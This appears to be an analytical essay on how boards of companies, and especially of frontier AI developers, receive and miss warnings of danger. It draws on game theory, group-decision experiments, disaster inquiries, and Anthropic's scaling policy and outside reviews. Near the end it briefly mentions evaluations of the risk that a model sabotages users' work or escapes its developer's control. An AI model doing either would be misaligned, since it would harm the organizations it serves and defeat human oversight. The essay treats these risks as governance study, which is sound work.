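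With tests of AI models, executives can usually prove danger more easily than safety, although a board would learn more from proof of safety. If a model writes a workable plan for growing a pathogen, that shows it has the ability. A failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly and a more skillful attacker might succeed.

Penalties for lying also help. According to Sobel, even a tiny penalty, or a small chance that the sender is always honest and the receiver always credulous, can rule out the outcome in which words mean nothing. In the example above, that leaves the three broad categories. But a small penalty doesn't make the categories much narrower, and a large one is hard to apply to vague words. An executive who calls a danger of 0.50 "low" has arguably not lied. If the company had defined "low" as below 0.2, the board could show that he had misreported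 the danger. That is a good reason to define such words, even though readers tend to ignore the definitions.

### What people do in the laboratory

In experiments, people tell each other more than the model predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, for 30 rounds of a similar game. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100, and the receiver tried to match it after reading the sender's message. In half the rounds, the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number 80 points above the target, and in the other half, 40 points above it.

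Receivers' choices followed the target fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.47 when senders could only pick a number and 0.64 when they could write freely, even though the model predicts that no message would be credible with the 80-point gap and only two would be with the 40-point gap. Receivers got closer to the target when the gap was smaller, as the model predicts. Senders tended to exaggerate by adding to the true number, but receivers could still infer a good deal from the result.

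Free text benefited senders more than receivers. With the wider gap, senders who could write earned about $1.16 more per round than those who sent numbers, while receivers gained about $0.14, too little to distinguish from chance. A narrative board paper may similarly improve communication but mostly benefit its author. However, the participants were students with no careers at stake, who played for about $20 and changed partners every round.

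*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) also found that receivers relied on messages more than the theory predicts. Most directors probably do the same, giving management's word some weight without fully correcting for management's interests. Telling directors about those interests helps only partly. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts pandered to the decision maker, who discounted their recommendations, but not completely. Disclosing the experts' incentives could improve communication but didn't guarantee unbiased advice.

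A board can also consult someone with a different bias. If the head of safety wants 0.05 *more* caution than the board, the categories are reversed, and "high" covers 0.467 to 1. A board that heard "low" from the executive and "high" from the head of safety could conclude that the danger was between 0.467 and 0.533, a range that neither could have credibly reported alone. This assumes that each reports as if the board had no other source, and in practice each would adjust. Still, *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) confirmed in a more complicated game that receivers can get more information from two senders than from one, even when both senders' interests conflict with theirs overall. The benefit disappears if the head of safety reports through the executive, who can then reconcile the two accounts before the board sees either.

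### Why a CEO may tell a strict board less

The cheap talk model takes for granted that the executive reports something. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, ask when a chief executive would rather keep the board uninformed. In their model the board advises him, which he likes, and may also overrule him, which he doesn't. It does both better with his information. He therefore shares what he knows if

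V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v).

V is the average squared error in the choice of project without the board's advice, and v is the error that remains after good advice. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b is how much the CEO values staying in control. The left side is what he gains from the advice. On the right, I × v is the extra chance that an informed board will take the decision away from him. If it does, he loses b but gets a better-informed decision, so his net loss is b − v.

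A more independent board increases the right side of the inequality, so above some level of independence the CEO stops sharing information. The stockholders may then be better off with directors who are friendlier to him. How likely this is depends on how much he and the board disagree. In this model, choosing a project at the wrong end of the scale causes a loss of about 1. If the two sides' preferred projects are 0.05 apart, the CEO shares his information even with a fully independent board unless he values control at more than about 4.2. If they are 0.2 apart, that threshold falls to 0.43. The CEO is thus most likely to withhold information when his views differ most from the board's, which is also when the board has most reason to check on him.

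Adams and Ferreira conclude that requiring more independent directors can hurt stockholders in countries where companies have a single board, such as the United States. Some European countries divide the work between a management board, which advises the CEO, and a supervisory board, which can overrule him. The CEO can then share information with his advisers without the risk that they'll overrule him. Committees can separate the roles in a similar way. But a body that only supervises has no advice to offer in exchange for information. On this reasoning, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can't count on executives to volunteer bad news, so it needs the right to see documents and talk to staff directly.

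Like most such models, this one is hard to test directly because outsiders rarely know what a CEO kept from the board. It also assumes that the board can't punish him for withholding information. Adams and Ferreira justify this by noting that part-time directors may not know what to ask for. That seems right for AI, where few directors could name the test results they should have seen. The CEO may also doubt that directors have useful advice about biosecurity, in which case the left side of the inequality is close to zero and he has little reason to tell them anything.

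### What minutes of board meetings show

Companies seldom let researchers read their board minutes. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, each for one year between 2007 and 2009. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and recorded what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items by hand.

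About 58% of the items were updates that required no decision. When the boards did decide, they had more than one option in only 1% of cases. They went against the CEO completely in 0.9% of votes and partly in another 1.5%. They opposed the CEO, fully or partly, less often on business questions (1%) than on personnel and benefits (4.5%). Directors voted unanimously about 97% of the time.

Boards that almost never reject a proposal may still be active. A CEO who expects a refusal may change or drop the proposal, and directors may settle their objections with the CEO before the vote. The same boards asked for more information on 8% of items and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these or departed from the CEO's position in a vote. But a director who asks a question and then approves the only option presented has less influence than one who chooses between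 a March release and a six-week delay.

Two boards thought that their CEO's proposed budget was much too large. One sent it back and demanded cuts. The other approved the budget after its CEO said that he regarded interference in it as close to a vote of no confidence. Directors who doubt a safety plan face the same difficulty if the CEO takes their doubts as a personal attack.

At one company, operating results got so bad that the CEO stopped reporting them to the board. The directors had been receiving these figures regularly, and they eventually pressed him to leave. When directors expect the same figures in every report, a missing figure is itself a warning. A frontier AI company changes its tests with almost every model, so its directors may not notice when a test with unwelcome results disappears from the reports.

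In a third case, experts inside and outside a company disagreed about assumptions that would dramatically change its accounts. The directors were asked to choose between two sets, but they refused and told the experts to agree on one. The dispute lasted months before the board took a position. Directors who receive conflicting opinions about whether a model is dangerous might well respond the same way, and executives who expect this have an incentive to settle the disagreement before it reaches the board. The board would then get a single agreed view, with no sign that anyone had disputed it.

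The sample covers only eleven companies, and they are unusual. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 per meeting and had no financial stake in their company's performance. The minutes also omit private conversations between directors and the CEO. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the pattern resembles what interviews have found at large American companies, where directors tend to avoid confrontation. This resemblance makes the results more credible, but none of the companies studied faced a decision similar to releasing a frontier model.

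### What directors know about AI

Surveys suggest most boards now discuss AI without knowing much about it. In a 2025 survey of 211 respondents by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, more than 62% said their boards set aside agenda time for AI. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports that only 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt their company, and 21% had checked where the company was already using it. About 11% had approved an annual AI budget.

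The CLS Blue Sky Blog cites a 2025 EY survey in which two-thirds of directors said their boards didn't know enough about AI, and a 2026 survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects in which 26% said their boards discussed AI at every meeting. The 26% is compatible with the NACD's 62%, which could include boards that set aside time for AI only once a year. The respondents mostly sit on the boards of companies that buy AI, and their main concerns are returns on investment and competition. Directors of frontier developers presumably know more, but understanding how a company makes money from AI doesn't equip a director to judge a virology test.

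Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which managers set the terms on which the board oversees them. They suggest bringing in outside experts and rehearsing responses to simulated crises. One company had its directors respond to a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system, which revealed gaps in the company's procedures. An AI developer could do the same with a simulated warning from its safety team to find out, with little effort, whether the warning reaches the board and whether the directors understand it.

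Boards have had longer to learn about cyber risk, which is also technical and occasionally catastrophic for a company. On a panel held by the consulting firm McKinsey and the NACD, the director Manjula Talreja recalled that the security chief used to show the audit committee a heat map (a colored risk matrix), and said that with AI "those days are gone". In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Rich Isenberg, a partner at the firm, says that fewer than 25% of boards look at cybersecurity measures related to business impact. Directors can't learn from a count of blocked attacks, for instance, how long the company could operate if one succeeded.

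Isenberg also advises directors to worry when a security team assures them that the company already has strong controls. This fits the cheap talk model, in which reassurance is the least precise kind of report. Another panelist, the director Guy Gecht, described a better way to get information. After a faulty software update at another company caused a worldwide outage in 2024, he asked the two public companies on whose boards he sat how they would avoid the same thing. His question led to a review of their crisis plans. Executives would find it harder to answer a question about a real failure with just a color rating. However, the opinions and recollections of a few experienced people don't establish which kind of briefing leaves directors best informed.

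Security chiefs also have more data to give boards than heads of AI safety do. Attackers test a company's defenses every day, so a security chief can report how many attacks got through and how long staff took to notice them. Nobody has comparable figures for a model escaping its developer's control.

### Facts that only one director knows

Once information reaches the board, the directors still have to share it with each other. Suppose six directors must choose between releasing a model and delaying it. All six know the same three reasons for release. There are also six equally good reasons for delay, but each director knows only one, and each knows a different one, perhaps from a committee, an earlier job or a conversation with an engineer. Each director therefore knows more reasons for release than for delay, even though the board as a whole has six reasons for delay and only three for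 release, and so should delay.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Some groups had full information about every candidate. In others, the researchers divided the best candidate's merits among the members, so that each member saw a stronger case for another candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement, which the paper introduced, a hidden profile. Most of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, but most of the others didn't, even though their members together had all the facts and could talk freely.

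Part of the reason is probability. Suppose that each of the six directors has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact known to only one director comes up 30% of the time. A fact known to all six comes up 88% of the time, because the chance that everyone fails to mention it is 0.7 to the sixth power, or 12%. On average the board will hear about 2.6 of the three shared reasons for release and 1.8 of the six unshared reasons for delay, so the discussion favors the wrong choice even though no one has hidden anything.

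Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. They also spent much more of their discussion on what everyone already knew. Groups did better when they covered more of the available information.

People arrive at a discussion with a preference and tend to give less weight to new facts that contradict it, so a director who has already decided on a March release may not change her mind even after hearing all six reasons for delay. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group must improve both its discussion and its members' thinking, and they look at how intensive and how biased each one is.

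The experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because researchers design a hidden profile so that the shared facts favor the wrong choice, while on a real board they often favor the right one. But directors' shared facts come mainly from the board paper, which management writes. If the paper is slanted, all the directors share the slant, and anything one of them has learned elsewhere is less likely to come up.

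### Discussion among people who already agree

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In 1961 James Stoner asked people what odds of success they would require before advising someone to take a risk, such as leaving a secure job for a more promising one. After discussing the cases in groups, people accepted worse odds than they had on their own. Later experiments found that groups whose members leaned toward caution became more cautious. Psychologists call this group polarization. Members who lean the same way mostly offer each other arguments for that side, some of which are new to their listeners. People may also shift their position to be at least as committed as their colleagues.

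Discussion could amplify any slant in a board paper. If a reassuring summary leaves most directors mildly in favor of release, an hour's discussion might leave them strongly in favor. An alarming summary could lead to strong support for delay in the same way. Discussion may still help when two wordings of a risk are equivalent, because one director can point that out. But on questions of judgment, such as whether a laboratory novice could really grow a virus, the majority's arguments may win because there are more of them.

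Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes two problems with this research: laboratory groups usually receive more information than real groups would have, and it is hard to judge a decision's quality without being influenced by its outcome.

Disagreement among members is the best-supported remedy. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave a hiring problem to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even when none of them had initially favored that person. They also talked more intensively and paid somewhat more attention to facts that only one member knew. The Israeli minutes show a roughly similar pattern, in that larger boards asked for more information, although they were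 also more often divided when they voted.

A chair can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. The paper recommends the technique only for teams used to criticizing each other constructively, which many boards are not, judging by the directors who backed down over the budget.

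Asking directors to write down their own estimates of the danger before the discussion would be easier and less confrontational than assigning someone to disagree. If one director writes 1% and another writes 20%, the chair has found a real disagreement, and each can explain what she knows that the other doesn't. If all of them write 1%, they may be right, or they may agree only because they all read the same summary.

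## Inquiries and court rulings after disasters in other industries

Courts and inquiries have compiled unusually detailed records of five disasters in other industries, involving an ice cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer, two banks and the space shuttle Columbia.

A warning can fail because nobody sends it to the people in charge, because it reaches them in a misleading form, or because they understand it and disregard it. Better reports do little when directors already understand a danger and accept it. The records are better evidence of what people sent than of what the recipients understood, so it is hard to prove that anyone knowingly disregarded a warning.

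### Warnings that stopped below the board

The board of Blue Bell, the ice cream maker in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, seems to have heard almost nothing about the company's food safety problems. According to Strine's summary of the complaint, regulators repeatedly found hygiene problems at the company's plants from 2009 onwards, including condensation dripping into cartons and a spider near the ingredients. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule about which results management had to pass on.

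In April 2014 Blue Bell had more positive listeria tests and three results far above the legal limits for coliform bacteria, a sign of poor hygiene. The minutes of that month's board meeting mention only a brief discussion of two plants and "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency. This and the favorable audit that directors heard about in September gave them an incomplete and misleading picture.

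On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials told the company that its products had tested positive for listeria. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. After a limited recall began on February 23, the directors heard that regulators were working on the problem and that more information would follow. They left the response to management, and after a further recall in March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff. By then they knew the problem was serious, though the minutes don't show how serious they thought it was.

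A lower court had read the same record differently and dismissed the suit. It noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside testing, and that executives regularly reported to the board on operations. In its view, the stockholder was complaining about how well the reporting worked, not that there was none. An AI company could likewise have thorough testing procedures and executives who report every quarter, while its directors hear only about the tests that went well.

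At Credit Suisse, many more people below the board knew about the danger from Archegos, the private investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos could not pay its debts. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents. Archegos had used contracts called swaps to bet on shares, and it gave the bank a deposit, known as margin, to cover possible losses. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on new swaps from an average of about 20% of the value of the shares to 7.5%.

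The deposit was also fixed in dollars. A deposit of $7.5 million on $100 million of shares covers a fall of 7.5%, but if the shares double in value, the same deposit covers a fall of only 3.75%. The bank had a contractual right to demand more when Archegos's position in a stock passed an agreed size, but never used it, apparently for fear of losing the client. Archegos persistently exceeded the bank's risk limits, and some employees raised concerns. A committee overseeing the bank's exposure to clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021, but did not escalate the matter. Hetzner (2021) reported that senior management did not know about the exposure until the collapse.

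Credit Suisse concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous", and that staff had all the information they needed. The warning did not reach the board because the people below it who had the warning did little about it. A rule that automatically sent any long-running breach to the board might have fixed this, because it would not have depended on the judgment of people who wanted to keep the client. A better format for board papers would not have fixed the problem.

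*Risk* magazine's *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on the risks of the units that held the trades. The bank's inquiry did not mention these reports, and it is not known who was responsible for them. If they included the breaches, someone senior may have received the warning in a routine document and missed it.

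### What Boeing's directors heard after the first crash

Boeing's directors received several messages about a dangerous aircraft, and nearly all of them were reassuring. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a program called MCAS had pushed the plane's nose down. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed stockholders to sue the directors. This case came before the one that led to the August 2026 ruling on red flags. Zurn's account comes from the stockholders' complaint and from documents Boeing had to hand over.

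Before the first crash, Boeing employees' safety concerns went to a review group of mid-level managers, which had no way of reporting to the board. In July 2018 Boeing's testing department warned executives in a letter that safety margins were eroding. According to the complaint, the manager who forwarded the letter to the chief engineer described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits.

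After the crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the directors several times. The table shows four of his messages.

| Date | What he told the directors | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2018 | The crashed plane had a damaged airspeed indicator, and the MAX fleet was safe | MCAS and its reliance on one sensor |
| November 13, 2018 | A newspaper was wrong to say that Boeing had withheld information, and the crew was to blame | That pilots had no training on MCAS |
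| January 16, 2019 | Boeing was exploring software "enhancements" that would further improve safety | That Boeing's own analysis had found the risk unacceptable without a change |
| February 13, 2019 | Work on the "enhancement" continued, and the stock had reached a record high | The crash |

After the first crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal accident every two to three years unless Boeing changed it. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 132 days, the time that passed before the second crash, was between 11% and 17%. None of the messages to the directors that Zurn describes included the estimated accident rate. The word "enhancement" framed the repair of a dangerous fault as an extra gain in safety.

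The directors may have heard more than the emails show. On November 21, Muilenburg invited them to an "optional" call. It was held on November 23 and was the first time the board had met since the crash. His talking points explained MCAS and the planned software update, but there are no minutes, so it is unclear how much of this he said.

The directors also had reasons to ask questions. One had sent Muilenburg a summary of the newspaper report, and the FAA had publicly declared the condition unsafe. Yet at a two-day meeting in December, the board allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters, and another five to eight "watch items", including delays to MAX deliveries. In February it postponed any investigation of its own at least until the regulators had finished. This is the closest the directors came to disregarding a warning, although by then they had heard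 for months that the plane was safe.

After the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that another company where he had been a director began every board meeting with product safety, before finances. But he wanted to announce the meeting carefully, so that nobody would think the board had lost confidence in management. In April the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX and examined MCAS critically for the first time. Boeing's vice president for commercial airplane safety also first presented to the board that month, which suggests that the directors could have had much of this information earlier if they had asked.

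### The Columbia slide

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage and reported their results in slides, one of which later became famous. The NASA managers in charge of the flight read the slides. Like company directors, they depended on a summary of technical work that others had done.

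According to the title of the crucial slide, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the engineers' method tended to overstate damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The last line gave the volume of the foam that hit the wing as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the 3-cubic-inch pieces in the tests, so the tests provided little support for the title. The wing failed as the shuttle returned to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

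The official inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, thought it was easy to see how a senior manager could read this slide and not realize that lives were at risk. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information whose analysis the inquiry used, notes that both the inquiry and a later review in 2005 judged slides unsuitable for engineering reports. An AI developer would repeat the flaw if it praised its model's safeguards in the headline of a board paper and left until the last line that each tester had spent an hour trying to break them, when real attackers have months.

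Design Observer (2003) argued that PowerPoint was probably not a major cause of the accident, and some of the evidence supports this view. Engineers had asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which might have shown the damage, but managers dropped the requests. One engineer wrote but never sent an email calling that decision wrong and close to irresponsible. According to an account reproduced by The Cynefin Co, the team's chair repeatedly said at a meeting on January 24 that the foam posed no danger to the flight, and she cut off an engineering manager who was describing the uncertainties. A clearer slide might have alerted someone else on the team, but it probably would not have changed her mind.

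### Silicon Valley Bank's broken limits

The board of Silicon Valley Bank had a committee, risk limits and regular reports, so the bank's failure is harder to classify. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes how the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of its customers' money in long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. If rates rose by one percentage point, the roughly $90 billion of bonds that it planned to hold to maturity would lose about 6% of their value, or roughly $5.6 billion. Because 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

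The bank had two measures of this risk. One estimated how a change in interest rates would affect its income, generally over the next year, and the other estimated how it would affect the value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (2023), the board's formal statement of acceptable risk included only the income measure, and only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. It therefore did not cover a sharp rise in rates, which is what happened in 2022.

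The bank had exceeded its limits on the value measure on and off since 2017. Staff reported this to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew. It seems that some directors never received the warning and others set it aside. The committee's members may have stopped paying attention to the limits because the bank kept exceeding them without visible harm.

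In April 2022 managers also lowered the reported risk by assuming, on weak evidence, that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. The bank's actual position did not change. Boeing's engineers had made a similar assumption about MCAS. They calculated that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four, which made a serious accident look nearly impossible. Directors who see only the final estimate can't tell that it depends on such an assumption. A good board paper would include the assumption that matters most and how much the estimate changes if that assumption is wrong.

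From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could cope with heavy withdrawals. At the end of August the 30-day test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion. Managers called this an "operational" shortfall, arguing that the bank only needed better arrangements for borrowing against its bonds. The Federal Reserve's supervisors accepted the term at the time, but its review treats the shortfall as an apparent breach of the rules. In October, for reasons that are unclear, managers changed the test's assumptions again, cutting the cash it required by about $13 billion.

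The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says that management's updates did not properly highlight these problems to the board until November 2022. It also says that executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. This gave them a reason to understate problems in their reports, as the cheap talk model assumes. The board's papers for January and February still gave no sign that the directors were considering the bank's restructuring options more urgently. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

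### How many were failures of communication?

The table sorts the main failures in the five cases. "Set aside" means people had the warning and did little about it, even where the records leave some doubt about how well they understood it.

| Case | Never sent | Misleading | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Positive listeria tests | Good news without the bad | Board left the recall to management |
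| Boeing | Employees' safety concerns | Updates after the first crash | Board delayed its own investigation |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Broken limits, to the full board | Softer assumptions and the "operational" label | Risk committee knew of the broken limits |
| Archegos | Broken limits, to the board | None found | Managers below the board knew of the broken limits |
| Columbia | An engineer's email | The slide about the foam tests | Managers dropped requests for pictures |

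Nine of these 14 failures involved communication, and every case had at least one of them. The count is rough, because another reader could reasonably divide the events differently. The failures also affected each other. Boeing's directors might have investigated sooner if Muilenburg had given them the FAA's estimate, and the engineer at NASA might have sent his email if he had expected his managers to listen.

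Better communication would probably have made the most difference at Blue Bell and Boeing, where directors lacked basic facts that management had. Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the MAX after the first crash if it had known what it learned afterwards. Better communication would probably have made the least difference in the Archegos case, because the people who knew most about the danger could have reduced it themselves and didn't. Silicon Valley Bank and Columbia fall in between.

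### What disaster records leave out

In all five cases, people underestimated the danger. That doesn't show that boards usually do, because inquiries into disasters don't cover companies that worried too much. Court rulings have the same limitation, since nobody sues directors over a crash that didn't happen. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe the ruling as one of a series that followed a "corporate trauma".

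Because inquiries usually examine only companies that had disasters, they can make poor reporting look more harmful than it is. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies send their boards poor reports, and that 1% of companies have a disaster whether their reports are good or bad. On average, ten companies would have disasters, six of them with poor reports. The inquiries would find poor reporting in most of the disasters and might well blame it, although it had caused none of them. To discover this, investigators would also have to examine the reports of companies that had no disaster.

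Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. If the FAA's estimate was right, the chance of no second crash by March 10 was about six in seven, and without a crash few people would have heard about the board's decision to wait. At Silicon Valley Bank, outside experts missed the danger too. On March 1, 2023, nine days before the bank failed, 12 stock analysts rated its shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and only one a "sell". The bank had disclosed large unrealized losses on its bonds, though analysts could not see its internal stress tests.

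Some of these sources are more reliable than others. The allegations in the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings were never tested at trial because both suits settled, with Boeing's directors settling for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. When Boeing produced no document showing that its board had discussed a subject, the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, could infer that none existed. That inference is reasonable in a lawsuit, but the board may have had conversations that nobody wrote down.

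The two bank inquiries examined the facts in more depth, but their sponsors had interests of their own. Credit Suisse's board commissioned the Archegos report, which placed most of the blame on people below the board. The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main supervisor, named the bank's board and management as the first cause of the failure, although it also criticized its own supervisors at length. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the documents are still better evidence than directors' recollections. For example, Boeing's lead director told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash, but 25 days had passed before it met.

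Archegos had borrowed from several banks, so its collapse allows a rough comparison between Credit Suisse and banks that faced the same danger and escaped it. BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse* says that other banks' risk systems allowed them to respond in time, and cites the chief executive of Goldman Sachs praising his bank's "prompt action". This suggests that the danger was visible before it was too late. But BDO's account does not say what Goldman's directors knew or whether they were involved. The bank may have escaped because a few traders acted quickly, without any warning reaching the board.

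Overreactions to risk have also done harm, though board minutes seldom document them. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the program after some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials had to decide before they knew whether the virus would spread. Many people now remember the program as a blunder, but if the virus had spread, an inquiry might have criticized the officials for vaccinating too few people.

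## What AI developers' rules and documents tell their boards and investors

Some frontier AI developers have published rules on what information their boards should receive before something goes wrong, and Anthropic's are unusually detailed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

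In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, whereas California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured. A director who reads in one of these reports that a risk is low therefore learns little about accidents that might kill a few hundred people.

### How a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's board

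The policy sets out four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models.
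4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The directors therefore normally learn about the risk and the decision at the same time. They could still overrule the executives, since the law leaves the board in charge, but reversing a decision is harder than withholding approval. The Israeli boards whose minutes researchers studied almost never went against their chief executives. Anthropic does not time Risk Reports to releases, so customers may have used a model for months before the board reads the full assessment of it. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy includes no step for sending that analysis to the board.

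The board also partly overlaps with the people who approve the report. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists chief executive Dario Amodei as a director and president Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. The LTBT is the more independent of the two recipients because its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

The procedure's best feature is that the board receives the internal comments along with the report. A director who reads that two of the company's own biologists think a test was too easy can ask about that test. Experiments on group decisions suggest that visible disagreement like this helps. But employees know when they write these comments that the chief executive will read them. The fourth step also does not mention the outsiders' comments, so the executives could pass those on, but the policy does not require them to.

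### When the board has to approve

The order changes when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its competitors, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also considers how dangerous the world would be if every developer had similar models and practices, because small increases in risk add up. If rival models already create a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack this year, and a new model would raise it to 2.1%, the developer can truthfully tell its board that the model adds only a tenth of a percentage point. If ten developers each release a model on the same argument, the risk rises to about 3%.

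However, the policy does not name anyone outside management to decide whether the comparison plays a "major role". Executives need the comparison mainly when they think the overall risk is high. If they conclude that it is low, they can defend the decision without mentioning competitors, and the decision stays with them. By choosing between "low" and "high", executives therefore help determine whether they keep control of the decision. They may have good reasons for choosing "low", but the board should know about this incentive when it reads the report.

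The board has more control over the rules themselves. It must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the LTBT, and Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2026 versions separate what Anthropic will do by itself from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

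The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points held by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) among the most important commitments, but thinks the policy depends on trust because the company can change it at any time. The May and July versions of the policy both revised a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave technical reasons, which may well be sound, but directors voting on such a change would want to know whether any model in development was about to cross the old threshold.

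### Outside reviewers and complaints from staff

Anthropic must brief the LTBT regularly on its Risk Reports, including model training, test results and safeguards. It added this requirement to its policy in April (Anthropic, 2026). The LTBT can now also request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the LTBT had not requested a review of the August report, and he thinks it should request one next time.

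Without such a request, Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a degree the policy defines and leaves out so much from its public version that a reader could not tell whether to agree with it. Even an extremely capable model would therefore not require a review if Anthropic published nearly the whole report.

The timing of outside review is also a problem. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Directors may therefore have read the company's account and finished discussing it before they see any independent criticism. Anthropic wants to work toward finishing the outside review first and may later require it.

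Reviews of the February findings show what directors could miss. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's case on two dangers. The first was sabotage, in which a model tampers with the work of an organization that uses it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak. It added that it was more confident because the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone deciding whether to release the model could not have had that evidence.

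The second danger was that models might automate research so quickly that catastrophe followed. Anthropic also rated this risk "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR was criticizing the argument and did not necessarily think the risk was high. But a director who had only Anthropic's summary would have seen nearly the same wording for both dangers and could not have known that METR was persuaded by the case for the first rating but not the second.

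Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the company found them justified, and immediate notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

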